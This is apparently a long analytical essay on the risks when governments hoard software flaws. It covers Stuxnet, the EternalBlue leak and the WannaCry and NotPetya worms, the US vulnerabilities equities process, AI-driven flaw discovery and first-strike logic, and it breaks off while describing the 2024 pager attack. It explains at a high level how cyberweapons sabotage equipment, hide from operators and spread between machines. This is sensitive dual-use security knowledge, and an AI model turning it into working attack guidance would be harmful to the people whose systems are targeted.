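A government that keeps a software flaw secret can estimate how long the secret will last, but it also needs to know what could happen if tools built on that flaw get out. Two such escapes are unusually well documented. In 2010 researchers found Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that the United States and Israel had used to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA.

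### Sabotage at Natanz

Iran enriched uranium at Natanz in centrifuges, whose rotors spin at up to 63,000 revolutions a minute. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) recounts reports that President George W. Bush disliked his two options, supporting an Israeli attack on the plant or relying on negotiations. He asked his staff for a third, and they proposed a cyber operation.

The worm took over the small industrial computers that controlled the centrifuges. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, describes two versions. The early one, which existed by 2007, raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges and replayed old sensor readings to hide the change. The 2009 version sped the rotors up by about a third for fifteen minutes, then a month later slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back to full speed. Either attack could crack rotors. Langner thinks the attackers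 avoided destroying everything at once so that the Iranians would blame their own equipment. He estimates that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack.

The attackers gave up some of this disguise in 2009. The early version reached a computer only if someone installed it or opened an infected file in Siemens engineering software. Langner suspects the attackers then lost access to the people who could carry it in. The later version could spread by itself through local networks and on USB sticks, using Windows zero-days. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* counts four, two for spreading and two for gaining fuller control of a computer.

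The early version of Stuxnet looked so much like ordinary engineering software that antivirus companies had a sample for about six years before they recognized it. But an analyst who saw several valuable exploits in one program would immediately know to look closer. In terms of Axelrod and Iliev's timing model, the zero-days helped the worm reach its target but reduced its stealth.

Others already knew about two of the four flaws. According to Symantec's timeline, another malicious program was using one of them in November 2008, and a security magazine published details of the other in April 2009. Microsoft patched neither until after Stuxnet was discovered. The attackers kept their advantage anyway, apparently because nobody who could repair the flaws had noticed.

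Symantec traced 12,000 Stuxnet infections back to five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. By the end of September 2010 the worm had reached about 100,000 computers, about 40% of them outside Iran. Langner thinks contractors carried it on their laptops to other clients, and that it then spread abroad through those clients' remote connections. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let it escape from Natanz, because the plant's infected controllers held only the sabotage code and not the part that infects Windows computers. Stuxnet sent its operators the network address of each computer it infected, so they probably expected it to spread.

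VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010, and within three months the attackers had lost much of what they had built. In July Verisign, which vouched for the origin of software, revoked two stolen certificates that had made parts of the worm look legitimate. Microsoft patched the two flaws the worm used to spread, one on 2 August and the other on 14 September. In August Iran cut the worm's connection to its operators. By then it had been in use for at least a year, and Symantec thought the attackers had probably completed their initial attack.

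### How far did Stuxnet delay Iran?

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used reports by international inspectors to estimate the damage. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when it had at most 8,692 installed. Officials close to the inspectors said that up to 10% could fail in a normal year, or about 870. Iran therefore seems to have lost more centrifuges in a few months than it would in a normal year.

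Stuxnet is a plausible cause of the centrifuge problems at Natanz. Its code refers to a motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, and a government official had given Albright's institute the same figure for these centrifuges in 2008. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controls Stuxnet targeted, and they could not rule out a batch of badly made centrifuges. Iran's president admitted only that software had caused problems in a "limited number" of them. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose during the same months.

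Estimates of the delay vary widely. US officials claimed eighteen months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in Inquiries Journal. Langner also estimates two years, and he doubts that a more destructive attack would have gained more time, because Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges for the 4,000 it was running. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) considers the evidence of any serious impact circumstantial and thinks the worm may even have helped Iran. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she argues that it made Iran guard its plants more carefully, while other countries left the programme to progress quietly because they believed it had suffered a major setback.

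The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, and quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that Stuxnet achieved at best a temporary slowdown. As Barzashka concedes, this growth doesn't rule out a delay, because Iran might have expanded faster without Stuxnet. But the two-year estimates depend on guessing how much faster, and the officials had an interest in presenting their operation as a success. A slowdown of some months fits the inspectors' figures more easily.

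### What remained useful after the discovery

Stuxnet's Windows exploits stopped working against anyone who installed Microsoft's patches, but many people did not. By July 2010, criminals were exploiting the USB flaw with another worm, Sality. Kaspersky's *The echo of Stuxnet* reports that the company's antivirus software detected exploits for this flaw more than 50 million times between November 2013 and June 2014, over three years after the patch. Almost two-thirds of the detections were on Windows XP, an old system. In 2016, according to Kaspersky's *Era of Exploits*, a quarter of users who encountered any exploit still encountered one for this flaw. These figures count attempts that Kaspersky's software detected, not successful break-ins, but attackers are unlikely to have kept trying if the exploit never worked.

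The techniques for sabotaging industrial equipment lasted longer because the manufacturer could not simply block them with a patch. At that level, Langner explains, Stuxnet used legitimate features of the Siemens controllers rather than zero-days. Anyone could now study how to insert code into a controller, feed it false readings or reach a guarded plant through its contractors. Langner thought that imitators would need far fewer resources than the original attackers if they chose easier targets, such as power stations, and did not try to disguise the attack.

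The attackers also revealed more than they needed to. The later version of Stuxnet used a simpler attack, but it still contained the switched-off code for their most sophisticated one, the early pressure attack. Langner considers that code the best evidence of what Stuxnet was for, and doubts that anyone would have found the early version without it.

Iran was among those who could learn from the code. Aanonsen cites scholars who argue that Iran's security services made cyber operations a priority after Stuxnet, though she criticizes how much the field has built on this one case.

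### Theft of EternalBlue

The NSA lost its tools without choosing to risk them in an operation. In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers published samples and offered the rest to the highest bidder. They released more over the following months, then published a large collection on 14 April 2017. According to Snopes (2017), it included exploits for most versions of Windows and evidence of break-ins at banks. The files were ready to run and came with a program for managing them.

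The most important of the leaked NSA tools was EternalBlue, which gave an attacker control of a Windows computer over a network. International Business Times' *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* reports that the agency had used it for about five years and that a former official called the intelligence it produced "unreal". Five years was close to the median lifetime of the flaws in Ablon and Bogart's study. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) reports that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft.

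The NSA privately warned Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that its hacking tools had been stolen. Goodin explains in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that the warning led to a patch in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. But NSA officials did not tell the public how serious the flaw was.

On 12 May, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak, attackers released WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to spread. It encrypted the files on each infected computer and demanded payment to unlock them. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official British inquiry, reports that the worm affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

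The WannaCry worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run England's public hospitals and related services, including 34 that were locked out of their own devices. Some of the others shut down their systems as a precaution and used pen and paper. Hospitals in five areas had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The National Health Service (NHS) cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, though no NHS organization is known to have paid the ransom. The damage would have been worse if a security researcher had not found a way to switch the worm off on the first evening.

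### Why a patch two months old was not enough

Many computers still lacked the March patch when WannaCry struck. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* acknowledges that updating can be a "formidable practical challenge" for customers with complicated systems. Hospitals with old computers seem an obvious example. On the day of the attack, Microsoft issued a patch for Windows XP, which it no longer supported (KNAU, 2017).

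In the NHS, however, most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. The National Audit Office attributes much of the problem to weak supervision. The central health IT body, NHS Digital, sent urgent alerts about the patch in March and April but could not order anyone to act on them. The health department had no formal way of checking who had complied. All 88 trusts that NHS Digital inspected before the attack had failed. Better-managed firewalls would have kept the worm out even where staff had not installed the patch.

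NotPetya, which appeared on 27 June, was harder to stop because it also spread to patched machines. SmarterMSP explains that it combined EternalBlue with Mimikatz, a tool that takes passwords from a computer's memory. If an administrator had logged in to an unpatched computer, for example, the worm could use the administrator's password to enter patched ones.

This meant that a few missed patches could do great damage. Suppose a company has 200 computers, and each has a 98% chance of being patched, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 are patched is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. A worm that needs the flaw every time would infect about four computers, but one that can also steal a useful password from any of those four may infect all 200.

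Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists* describes NotPetya as an attempt by Russian military intelligence to cripple essential Ukrainian services. Britain and the United States blamed Russia in February 2018, according to Fortune (2018), but Russia denied responsibility and noted that the worm had hit Russian computers too.

The best-documented losses were at multinational companies. The Council on Foreign Relations lists $200–300 million at the shipping company Maersk, $300 million at FedEx, about $150 million at the food company Mondelez and $300 million in one quarter at the drug maker Merck, which had to borrow vaccine from a US government stockpile. The security company Cybereason put companies' reported losses at $1.2 billion by late 2017. A common estimate of the total is $10 billion, most of which does not appear in these reports.

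Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) found in *Pirates without Borders* that the disruption spread from the companies NotPetya hit to their customers, which amplified the initial fall in profits fourfold. Customers could still lose money even if they had patched all their own computers, and those with few alternative suppliers suffered most.

### A copy in Chinese hands

At least one other outside group had NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. In 2019, Symantec's *Buckeye* revealed that the hacking group Buckeye had used a version of the NSA's DoublePulsar against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, more than a year before the tool was published. DoublePulsar is a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder run further code on a computer. Symantec does not name countries, but SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* reports that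 researchers have linked Buckeye to China's Ministry of State Security.

Buckeye probably did not get its copy from the same source as the Shadow Brokers. Its DoublePulsar seemed newer than the published one, and Buckeye never used the NSA hackers' program for managing their tools. Symantec thinks Buckeye may have recorded the network traffic of an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from that. It sees less evidence that Buckeye stole them from a poorly secured server or that an insider leaked them. Buckeye broke into computers by combining a flaw that the NSA's tools also exploited with a zero-day that the NSA's tools did not use. It may have captured only part of a tool and had to supply the rest, but it might also have had the whole tool and chosen to modify it.

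If Symantec's preferred explanation is right, the NSA armed an opponent by using its own tools. CBS News quotes Eric Chien of Symantec as saying the company had never seen this happen before. A former official had warned of a similar risk, that a target who discovered EternalBlue could use it against the US Defense Department.

The timing model represents this kind of loss poorly, because the tools still worked as long as Buckeye kept quiet. But the NSA no longer had them to itself, and nobody could ask Microsoft to fix the flaws until they noticed Buckeye exploiting them. Someone kept using Buckeye's exploit tool until at least September 2018, after the group seemed to have disappeared. Microsoft did not patch the additional flaw until March 2019.

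### Eight exploits for sale

An insider can also sell exploits without publishing them. Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the United States and its allies. He had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. Uren (2025) reports that he pleaded guilty in October 2025 to selling eight exploit components to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that claims to supply buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

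In February 2026, a US court sentenced him to 87 months in prison. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* reports that he had sold the exploits for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. ClearanceJobs' *U.S. Defense Contractor Faces 87 Months in Prison for Selling Secrets* (2026) reports that Trenchant estimated its loss at $35 million, and that the US Treasury sanctioned the broker in the same month. The sale price is a poor measure of the damage, since a thief can profit from selling an exploit for a small fraction of what it is worth to its owner.

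Prosecutors called the tools "incredibly powerful". According to Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, the defence said Williams had access to everything Trenchant made but sold only what he thought "least likely to create harm". Outsiders cannot tell which description is more accurate because it remains unclear which tools he sold. A private sale, unlike the Shadow Brokers' publication, does not let software makers examine the exploits, so users depend on Trenchant or its government customers to report the flaws.

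### Who bore the cost?

These losses differ in how many people received the tools and in whether anyone could warn the public in time:

| How the tools escaped | Who received them | Chance to warn users | Known costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet spread beyond its target | Anyone with an infected computer | Antivirus companies, once they found it | Its makers lost their exploits; owners of about 100,000 computers had to remove it |
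| Buckeye obtained NSA tools, perhaps by recording an attack | One group, possibly two | Little, until Symantec noticed in 2018 | Spying on organizations in Asia and Europe |
| The Shadow Brokers published stolen tools | Everyone | A month between patch and publication | Billions of dollars, mostly to companies, plus disruption to hospitals |
| Williams sold exploits | A broker and its customers | Depends on Trenchant or its customers reporting the flaws | $35 million to Trenchant; other victims unknown |

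The theft from the NSA was the most expensive, even though the agency had more warning than in the other cases. It also hurt the agency. The Shadow Brokers publicly identified a former member of the NSA's hacking group, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*. Task & Purpose's *An NSA cyber weapon is reportedly being used against American cities* says that hackers working for North Korea, Russia and China all began using EternalBlue. But the NSA had already gathered intelligence with the exploit for five years, while the hospitals and shipping companies had not benefited directly from it.

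Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison understates the problem, because a missile can be fired only once, while everyone who downloaded EternalBlue could use it repeatedly. It also leaves out that Microsoft wrote the flawed software. The people who released the worms were more directly to blame than Microsoft or the NSA, and NHS managers could have prevented much of the damage in England.

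If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, most Windows 7 computers would probably have had the patch long before WannaCry. Many older computers would not, judging by how often attackers still tried to exploit Stuxnet's USB flaw years after Microsoft fixed it. The agency would also have lost most of the intelligence that EternalBlue produced. An agency deciding alone can see that loss clearly, but has less reason to consider the cancelled appointments in another country's hospitals.

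## How does the US government decide whether to disclose a flaw?

On paper, US departments that exploit flaws and departments that defend American computers decide together whether to tell a software maker about a flaw, whichever agency found it. They do this through the vulnerabilities equities process (VEP), where "equities" means the interests each department has at stake. The process dates from 2010, but most agencies ignored it for the first few years, and the public still knows little about its results.

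### From a secret policy to Heartbleed

In January 2008 President George W. Bush signed a classified directive on cybersecurity. One of its tasks for officials was to work out how the government's offensive abilities could help defend its own networks. The VEP grew out of that work and took effect on 16 February 2010. Some of the pressure for disclosure came from the NSA's own hackers. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, and Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, write in *After the Flood* (2026) that these hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because the flaws were so dangerous.

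For about three years, agencies did not follow the policy. In *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the security newsletter Zero Day, Daniel says that only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it found during this period. It did so internally, without involving the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates departments for the president.

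The policy became public because of Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw that came to light in 2014. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known of the flaw for at least two years and had used it to gather intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, denied this. To support its denial, it revealed that the government had a formal process for such cases, which favoured disclosure. It did not mention that agencies had not followed the process for three years. According to *NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities* (2014), the NSC allowed an exception for "a clear national security or law enforcement need". Just Security noted that some people did not believe the government's denial.

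Later that month, in *Heartbleed*, Daniel (2014) listed nine things he wanted to know when an agency proposed keeping a flaw secret. He asked how widely the software was used in important systems, how much risk the flaw created if nobody patched it, how much harm an adversary or criminal could do with it, and whether the government would notice if someone did. He also asked how badly the government needed the intelligence, whether it could get the intelligence another way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it. Finally, he asked how likely someone else was to find the flaw and whether anyone could fix it.

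In *Thoughts on White House Statement on Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2014), the law professor Jack Goldsmith called Daniel's post admirable for explaining what was at stake. But Daniel didn't say how much each question should count, so two officials could agree on all nine answers and still disagree about whether to disclose the flaw. Officials may also be wrong about whether they would notice someone else exploiting it. Buckeye first used its copy of an NSA tool in 2016, and Symantec revealed this only in 2019. In December 2013, a panel appointed by Obama had recommended a stricter rule, under which the government would generally have zero-days fixed quickly and would use one only rarely, briefly and for high-priority intelligence.

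### One flaw's path through the 2017 charter

A lawsuit led the government to release the 2010 policy in 2016. Civil liberties groups complained that only government agencies took part in the decisions and that nobody seemed to represent the public. The Washington Times (2017) described growing concern about hoarded exploits and stolen government hacking tools. In November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the Trump administration published a revised charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). It says agencies should disclose flaws unless they have a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using them. The earlier policy had put more emphasis on the government's own interests.

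A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. Badly configured equipment and misuse of a product's legitimate features do not count. Zero-days like those Stuxnet used in Windows would qualify for review today, but its techniques for sabotaging Siemens controllers probably would not, although they were harder to fix. If a flaw affects an NSA-approved cryptographic function, the finder reports it to the NSA, which submits it.

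Suppose NSA analysts find a flaw in a router model used by both a hostile intelligence service and about 3,000 American clinics. The NSA describes the flaw to the executive secretariat of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) and recommends keeping it secret. The secretariat, which circulates information and keeps the records, is part of the NSA, so in this case the agency handles the paperwork for its own proposal.

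The secretariat has one business day to notify the other participants, who then have five to say whether the decision affects them. The health department is not a permanent member, so either it would have to ask to take part or the Department of Homeland Security would have to speak for the clinics. If Homeland Security objects, experts from the departments concerned have seven business days to discuss the case. If they can't agree, the case goes to the Equities Review Board.

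Ten departments and offices sit on the board: Defense, State, Justice, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, the CIA, ODNI and the White House budget office. Defense includes the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's main hacking force, and Justice includes the FBI. The board considers how many people depend on the router, what an intruder could do with the flaw, and whether a patch would reach the clinics. It weighs this against the flaw's intelligence value, and asks whether disclosure would expose other operations. It must also consider how relations with companies and foreign governments might suffer if they learned what the US government had known.

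The board normally meets once a month. It tries to reach a consensus, and votes if it can't. A department that disagrees with the result can appeal through the NSC, where the dispute may go as high as cabinet members. The board can also compromise. For instance, it might let the NSA use the router flaw only against the hostile service, or warn only a few organizations.

If the board decides to disclose, the NSA has seven business days to do so. When each step takes as long as the rules allow and the case just misses a monthly meeting, the process takes 1 + 5 + 7 + 21 + 7 = 41 business days, counting 21 business days in a month. That is about eight weeks, and the clinics then have to wait for a patch.

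If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year. Suppose that after four months a clinic reports a break-in through its router. The agency that learns of the break-in has to tell the secretariat, and the members have one business day to decide whether to disclose the flaw. They probably would, but by then the criminals may have been inside other clinics' networks for weeks.

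### Flaws that skip the review

According to Zero Day, agencies need not submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a similar arrangement. They must still report it to the board's chair and tell the other members how many flaws they have left out.

The FBI relied on a related gap in 2016. It had paid a private company for a way into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, but said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

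Without the exemption, the US government could disclose flaws it gets from sellers and allies, who might then stop offering them. But a seller usually wants a nondisclosure agreement so that it can sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers flaws that other people are especially likely to know about, which most need a review.

### What a disclosure rate hides

The government has said it discloses more than 90% of the flaws that go through the process. The first specific number came out as the Biden administration was ending, when Senator Ron Wyden published ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The one-page document reports that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws the board had considered in earlier years. The document does not include the number of flaws that agencies kept secret.

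These figures suggest that the board keeps more than a tenth of flaws secret at first. If it releases ten old flaws in a typical year, it must also keep at least ten new ones, or it would eventually run out. With 29 new flaws disclosed and at least ten kept, the disclosure rate at first review would be at most 29/39, or 74%. The claim of 90% could still be true if it includes flaws that the board releases later. The board may also have been clearing a backlog in 2023, which would make that year unusual.

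A flaw that agencies exploit for six years before disclosing it raises the disclosure rate as much as one they disclose within a week. The rate also doesn't reflect how serious each flaw is. An agency that disclosed nine flaws in obscure programs and kept EternalBlue would have a disclosure rate of 90%. Exempt flaws are left out of the rate. If the board reviewed 100 flaws and disclosed 90 while agencies exempted another 50, the rate would be 90%, but the government would have disclosed only 60% of the flaws it had.

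A percentage is also little help in estimating the size of the stockpile. If agencies kept ten new flaws a year and each stayed secret for 6.9 years, the mean in the RAND study, they would hold about 69 at any time. Yearly reviews would reduce that number, and exempt flaws would add to it.

The intelligence agencies do not record whether the makers patched the 39 disclosed flaws, so nobody can say how much the public gained from the disclosures. Congress receives more figures in a classified report, but Wyden's office told Zero Day that the report is not enough for proper oversight. An aide said the public cannot tell how often the departments agree or the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones.

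### How Britain and China handle flaws

Britain published a similar process in November 2018. GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, runs the process and also presumes that flaws should be disclosed. Technical experts consider each flaw first and pass disagreements to a board. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, chairs a committee for the hardest cases. This gives a defender more formal influence than in the United States, but the defender works for the same organization as the hackers. The process exempts flaws that allies have already reviewed and shared, and flaws in software that its maker no longer supports.

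Since September 2021, a Chinese rule has required companies that supply network products in China to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. The rule also forbids people from passing unpublished flaws to foreign organizations, except the product's own maker. Few companies can write and distribute a patch in two days, so the ministry will usually learn of a flaw while attackers can still use it. By contrast, the VEP covers only flaws that the US government knows about, and does not require private companies to report anything.

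A rule like China's could give a government a steady supply of flaws it does not have to find or buy. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, calls zero-days a strategic resource in the competition between the United States and China and asks whether the United States can acquire enough of them for the operations it wants to carry out. American officials who worry about a shortage have a reason to keep more of the flaws they already hold secret.

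### Should a government keep any flaws?

Daniel argued that keeping some flaws can provide intelligence the government could not get otherwise. It might use them to prevent a terrorist attack, stop the theft of American technology, or discover even more dangerous flaws that other hackers are using. Rob Joyce, the White House official who introduced the 2017 charter, made a similar case in a post, referring to "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017).

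The board has to compare this benefit with a risk it can't measure well. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and used to work at Microsoft, told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for it. Even Microsoft finds it hard to tell how many medical devices or bank machines contain a particular piece of its code. An agency that wants to keep a flaw can name the target it hopes to spy on, while a department that wants to disclose it may not know who would be hurt if it stayed secret. The board could easily give the agency's case too much weight because it is more specific.

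People who want the government to disclose nearly everything can also point to EternalBlue. The NSA may have judged correctly that nobody else was likely to find the flaw, but that did not help once someone stole the exploit. The United States also depends heavily on the same software as its opponents, and Daniel himself wrote that disclosure usually makes sense for this reason.

Disclosing nearly every flaw would still have drawbacks. Agencies may need zero-days to reach targets who are careful about security. Disclosure also protects people only if the maker produces a patch and users install it, as the router example shows. If the maker no longer supported the router, telling the public about the flaw might help criminals more than clinics.

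One option on Daniel's list, using a flaw for a short period and then disclosing it, would limit the risk without giving up all the intelligence. It would have lost most of EternalBlue's value, since the NSA used that exploit for about five years, but the agency would have had to argue for each extension instead of waiting for a reason to stop. The current yearly review should in principle have the same effect, though the government had already decided at least once to keep secret each of the ten old flaws disclosed in 2023.

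### More flaws than a board can review

Healey and Daniel argue that the United States must change how it keeps flaws for offensive use because AI will soon find so many more of them. The existing process would struggle with that volume. If AI gave American agencies 5,000 new flaws a year, the secretariat would have to circulate about 20 every business day, and a board that met monthly would face more than 400 at each meeting. The board could not discuss each flaw separately, so it would need general rules for whole classes of flaws or much more delegation.

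The yearly review would also be too slow if AI cut the mean life of a flaw to a fifth of the RAND figure, or about 1.4 years. Only about 48% of the flaws that the board kept would still be secret when it reviewed them a year later, and criminals might have found some of those without anyone noticing.

AI also makes flaws easier to replace, so the government gives up less by disclosing one, but fixing that flaw does little for users if the program contains hundreds more. Disclosure would then work better if agencies reported everything they find in important software. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) presents a paper that calls for governments, software makers and infrastructure operators to coordinate nationally and internationally, partly because AI is finding flaws in both the United States and China.

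Healey and Daniel treated the VEP as still in place in September 2026. Only the duty to report to Congress is law, so a president can change the rest of the process as long as the intelligence committees are told. In early 2025 Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration, which had promised more offensive cyber operations, reversing the presumption so that agencies would keep flaws secret unless there was a reason to disclose them.

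### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The administration's most visible response to the flood has been Gold Eagle, a new organization for getting flaws fixed. President Trump ordered it in June 2026, and it opened in July. According to the White House (2026), it collects reports of flaws from industry, coordinates checks on them and helps get the most urgent ones patched. The Treasury leads it, working with the Department of War (the new name for the Department of Defense) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps companies and agencies defend their systems.

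Participation is voluntary, which limits what Gold Eagle can do. One of its aims is to keep people from searching the same programs, but Moussouris points out in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that researchers elsewhere will keep searching whatever they like and reporting directly to the software's maintainers. She also doubts that a central body can set priorities for everyone, because a hospital and a bank may need to install the same patches in a different order.

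Experts disagree about how much help people need with checking reports. Moussouris wrote in July that checking was still largely human work, and that programmers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws on Anthropic's public list. By a later count, they had patched 421 of the 2,300 flaws Anthropic had disclosed, still under a fifth. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that worries about checking were "probably a bit outdated", since organizations had become much better at separating real flaws from false ones. Both could be right, because checking a flaw has become easier than fixing it. Lorenc thought the government could do more good by telling people about serious flaws and what to do about them.

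The reports go first to a system at Carnegie Mellon University, and Moussouris said the team there did not have enough funded analysts for a programme of this size. Reports could wait weeks or months. Alex Stamos, the security chief at another software security company, thought the government should rebuild CISA, which has lost many staff under Trump, instead of creating something new. The private sector had also started three coordination projects within a few months. But the government has information about foreign hackers' plans that these projects lack, and could use it to decide which patches are most urgent.

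A collection of unpatched flaws would also be a valuable target. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack more than a thousand separate projects and companies if they could steal the flaws from one place. Her concern is reasonable, since the NSA's tools were stolen and keys to CISA's cloud computing accounts sat in a public code repository for six months.

Companies may worry about what the government will do with their reports. The June order, quoted in Mayer Brown (2026), told the Treasury to work with the director of the NSA, among others, to set up the clearinghouse. In late July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the administration had not explained what confidentiality protections would apply. The VEP charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw, which could be read to include one that a company reports to Gold Eagle. Without a clear promise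 that agencies will not exploit reported flaws, a company that finds a serious one may prefer to tell only the software's maker.

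## Does a short-lived advantage push states to strike first?

A government that loses a zero-day usually loses a way into some computers, and it can look for another. But some other advantages could decide a war, and a government that expects to lose one may choose to fight while it still has it.

Strategists call a crisis stable if neither side gains by attacking first. Crisis stability became a central aim of American nuclear planning around 1960, largely through the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* notes that Albert Wohlstetter's paper "The Delicate Balance of Terror" profoundly influenced Schelling. The main way to make crises stable was to put nuclear weapons in underground silos and on submarines, where enough would survive a surprise attack to make attacking first pointless.

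### Fear of the other side's fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. Each might attack because it feared an attack, and each would know the other was reasoning the same way. He thought this might multiply a small initial risk.

Suppose two governments each see a 10% chance that the other will attack whatever happens, and each becomes half a percentage point more likely to attack for every point of risk it fears. The first 10 points add 5, so the risk is now 15%. Fear of that 15% risk raises the total to 17.5%, and the process continues towards 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20%, so fear doubles the original risk. If every point added nine-tenths of a point instead, the risk would climb towards 100%.

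The political scientist Robert Powell later argued that rational opponents would not enter such a spiral. A rational government attacks only if the risk of being attacked while it waits exceeds some level. If that level is 40% for both sides, and both know it, a 10% risk gives neither a reason to attack. Fearon adds in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that two governments that would each attack only because they expected the other to attack should be able to solve the problem by talking. Real governments know less about each other, so a spiral remains possible, but it can start only if there is some initial reason to attack.

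### Why promises may not prevent an attack

A perishable advantage can give states a reason to fight rather than settle. War is destructive, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should both do better by dividing the disputed territory without fighting. Fearon argues that they may still fail to settle because neither can trust the other to keep the deal.

Let the territory have a value of 1, and let war cost each side 0.10. The holder of the advantage has a probability p₁ of winning now and p₂ after the advantage is gone. Fighting now is worth p₁ − 0.10 to the holder. Later, the rival would give up as much as p₂ + 0.10 to avoid a war. It can promise more than that today, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once the advantage has gone. The holder therefore does better to attack if

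p₁ − 0.10 > p₂ + 0.10, or p₁ − p₂ > 0.20.

In general, a state with a short-lived advantage gains by attacking if waiting would reduce its chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. For example, if each side's cost is 0.10 and the state's chance would fall from 0.75 to 0.50, war now is worth 0.65 and the best later peace is worth 0.60, so the state should attack. If its chance would fall from 0.65 to 0.50, war now is worth 0.55, so it should accept the peace.

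This calculation leaves out anything the rival could hand over immediately. Suppose the territory produces benefits every year, the advantage lasts one year, and the discount factor is again 0.9. The first year's benefits are a tenth of the total. Even if the rival gave all of them to the holder, peace would be worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.64, still slightly less than the 0.65 from war.

The holder may also expect worse terms. In Fearon's version, the side gaining strength makes the demands, so the holder would later get only what a war was worth to it, 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Under those terms, a fall from 0.65 to 0.50 would be enough to make attack worthwhile.

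Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same logic in crises where whoever strikes first is more likely to win. A government that keeps negotiating shifts power towards its opponent by giving it the chance to strike first. In both situations the danger comes from a large, rapid shift in power. If power shifted slowly, the two sides could adjust the terms a little at a time.

Secrecy makes a deal even harder, because the rival doesn't know it should offer better terms, and the holder can't explain why without revealing the advantage.

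Fearon still doubts that this reasoning often causes wars by itself. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon thinks their fears made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes. An advantage too small to justify attack can still raise the risk of war by leaving less room for compromise. When each side has an even chance of winning, the governments in the example could agree on any share for the holder between 0.40 and 0.60. If a temporary advantage raises the holder's chances to 0.65, it wants at least 0.55, so the other government is more likely to offer too little by mistake.

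### The pager attack

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah members exploded in Lebanon and Syria. Hezbollah is an Iran-backed Lebanese armed group and political party. Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, had hidden explosives in the pagers and sold them to Hezbollah through front companies. Hezbollah's walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed at least 40 people, including a child, and injured more than 2,900, according to L'Orient Today's *Eliminating Nasrallah 'broke the Axis of Resistance,' says Benjamin Netanyahu* (2025).

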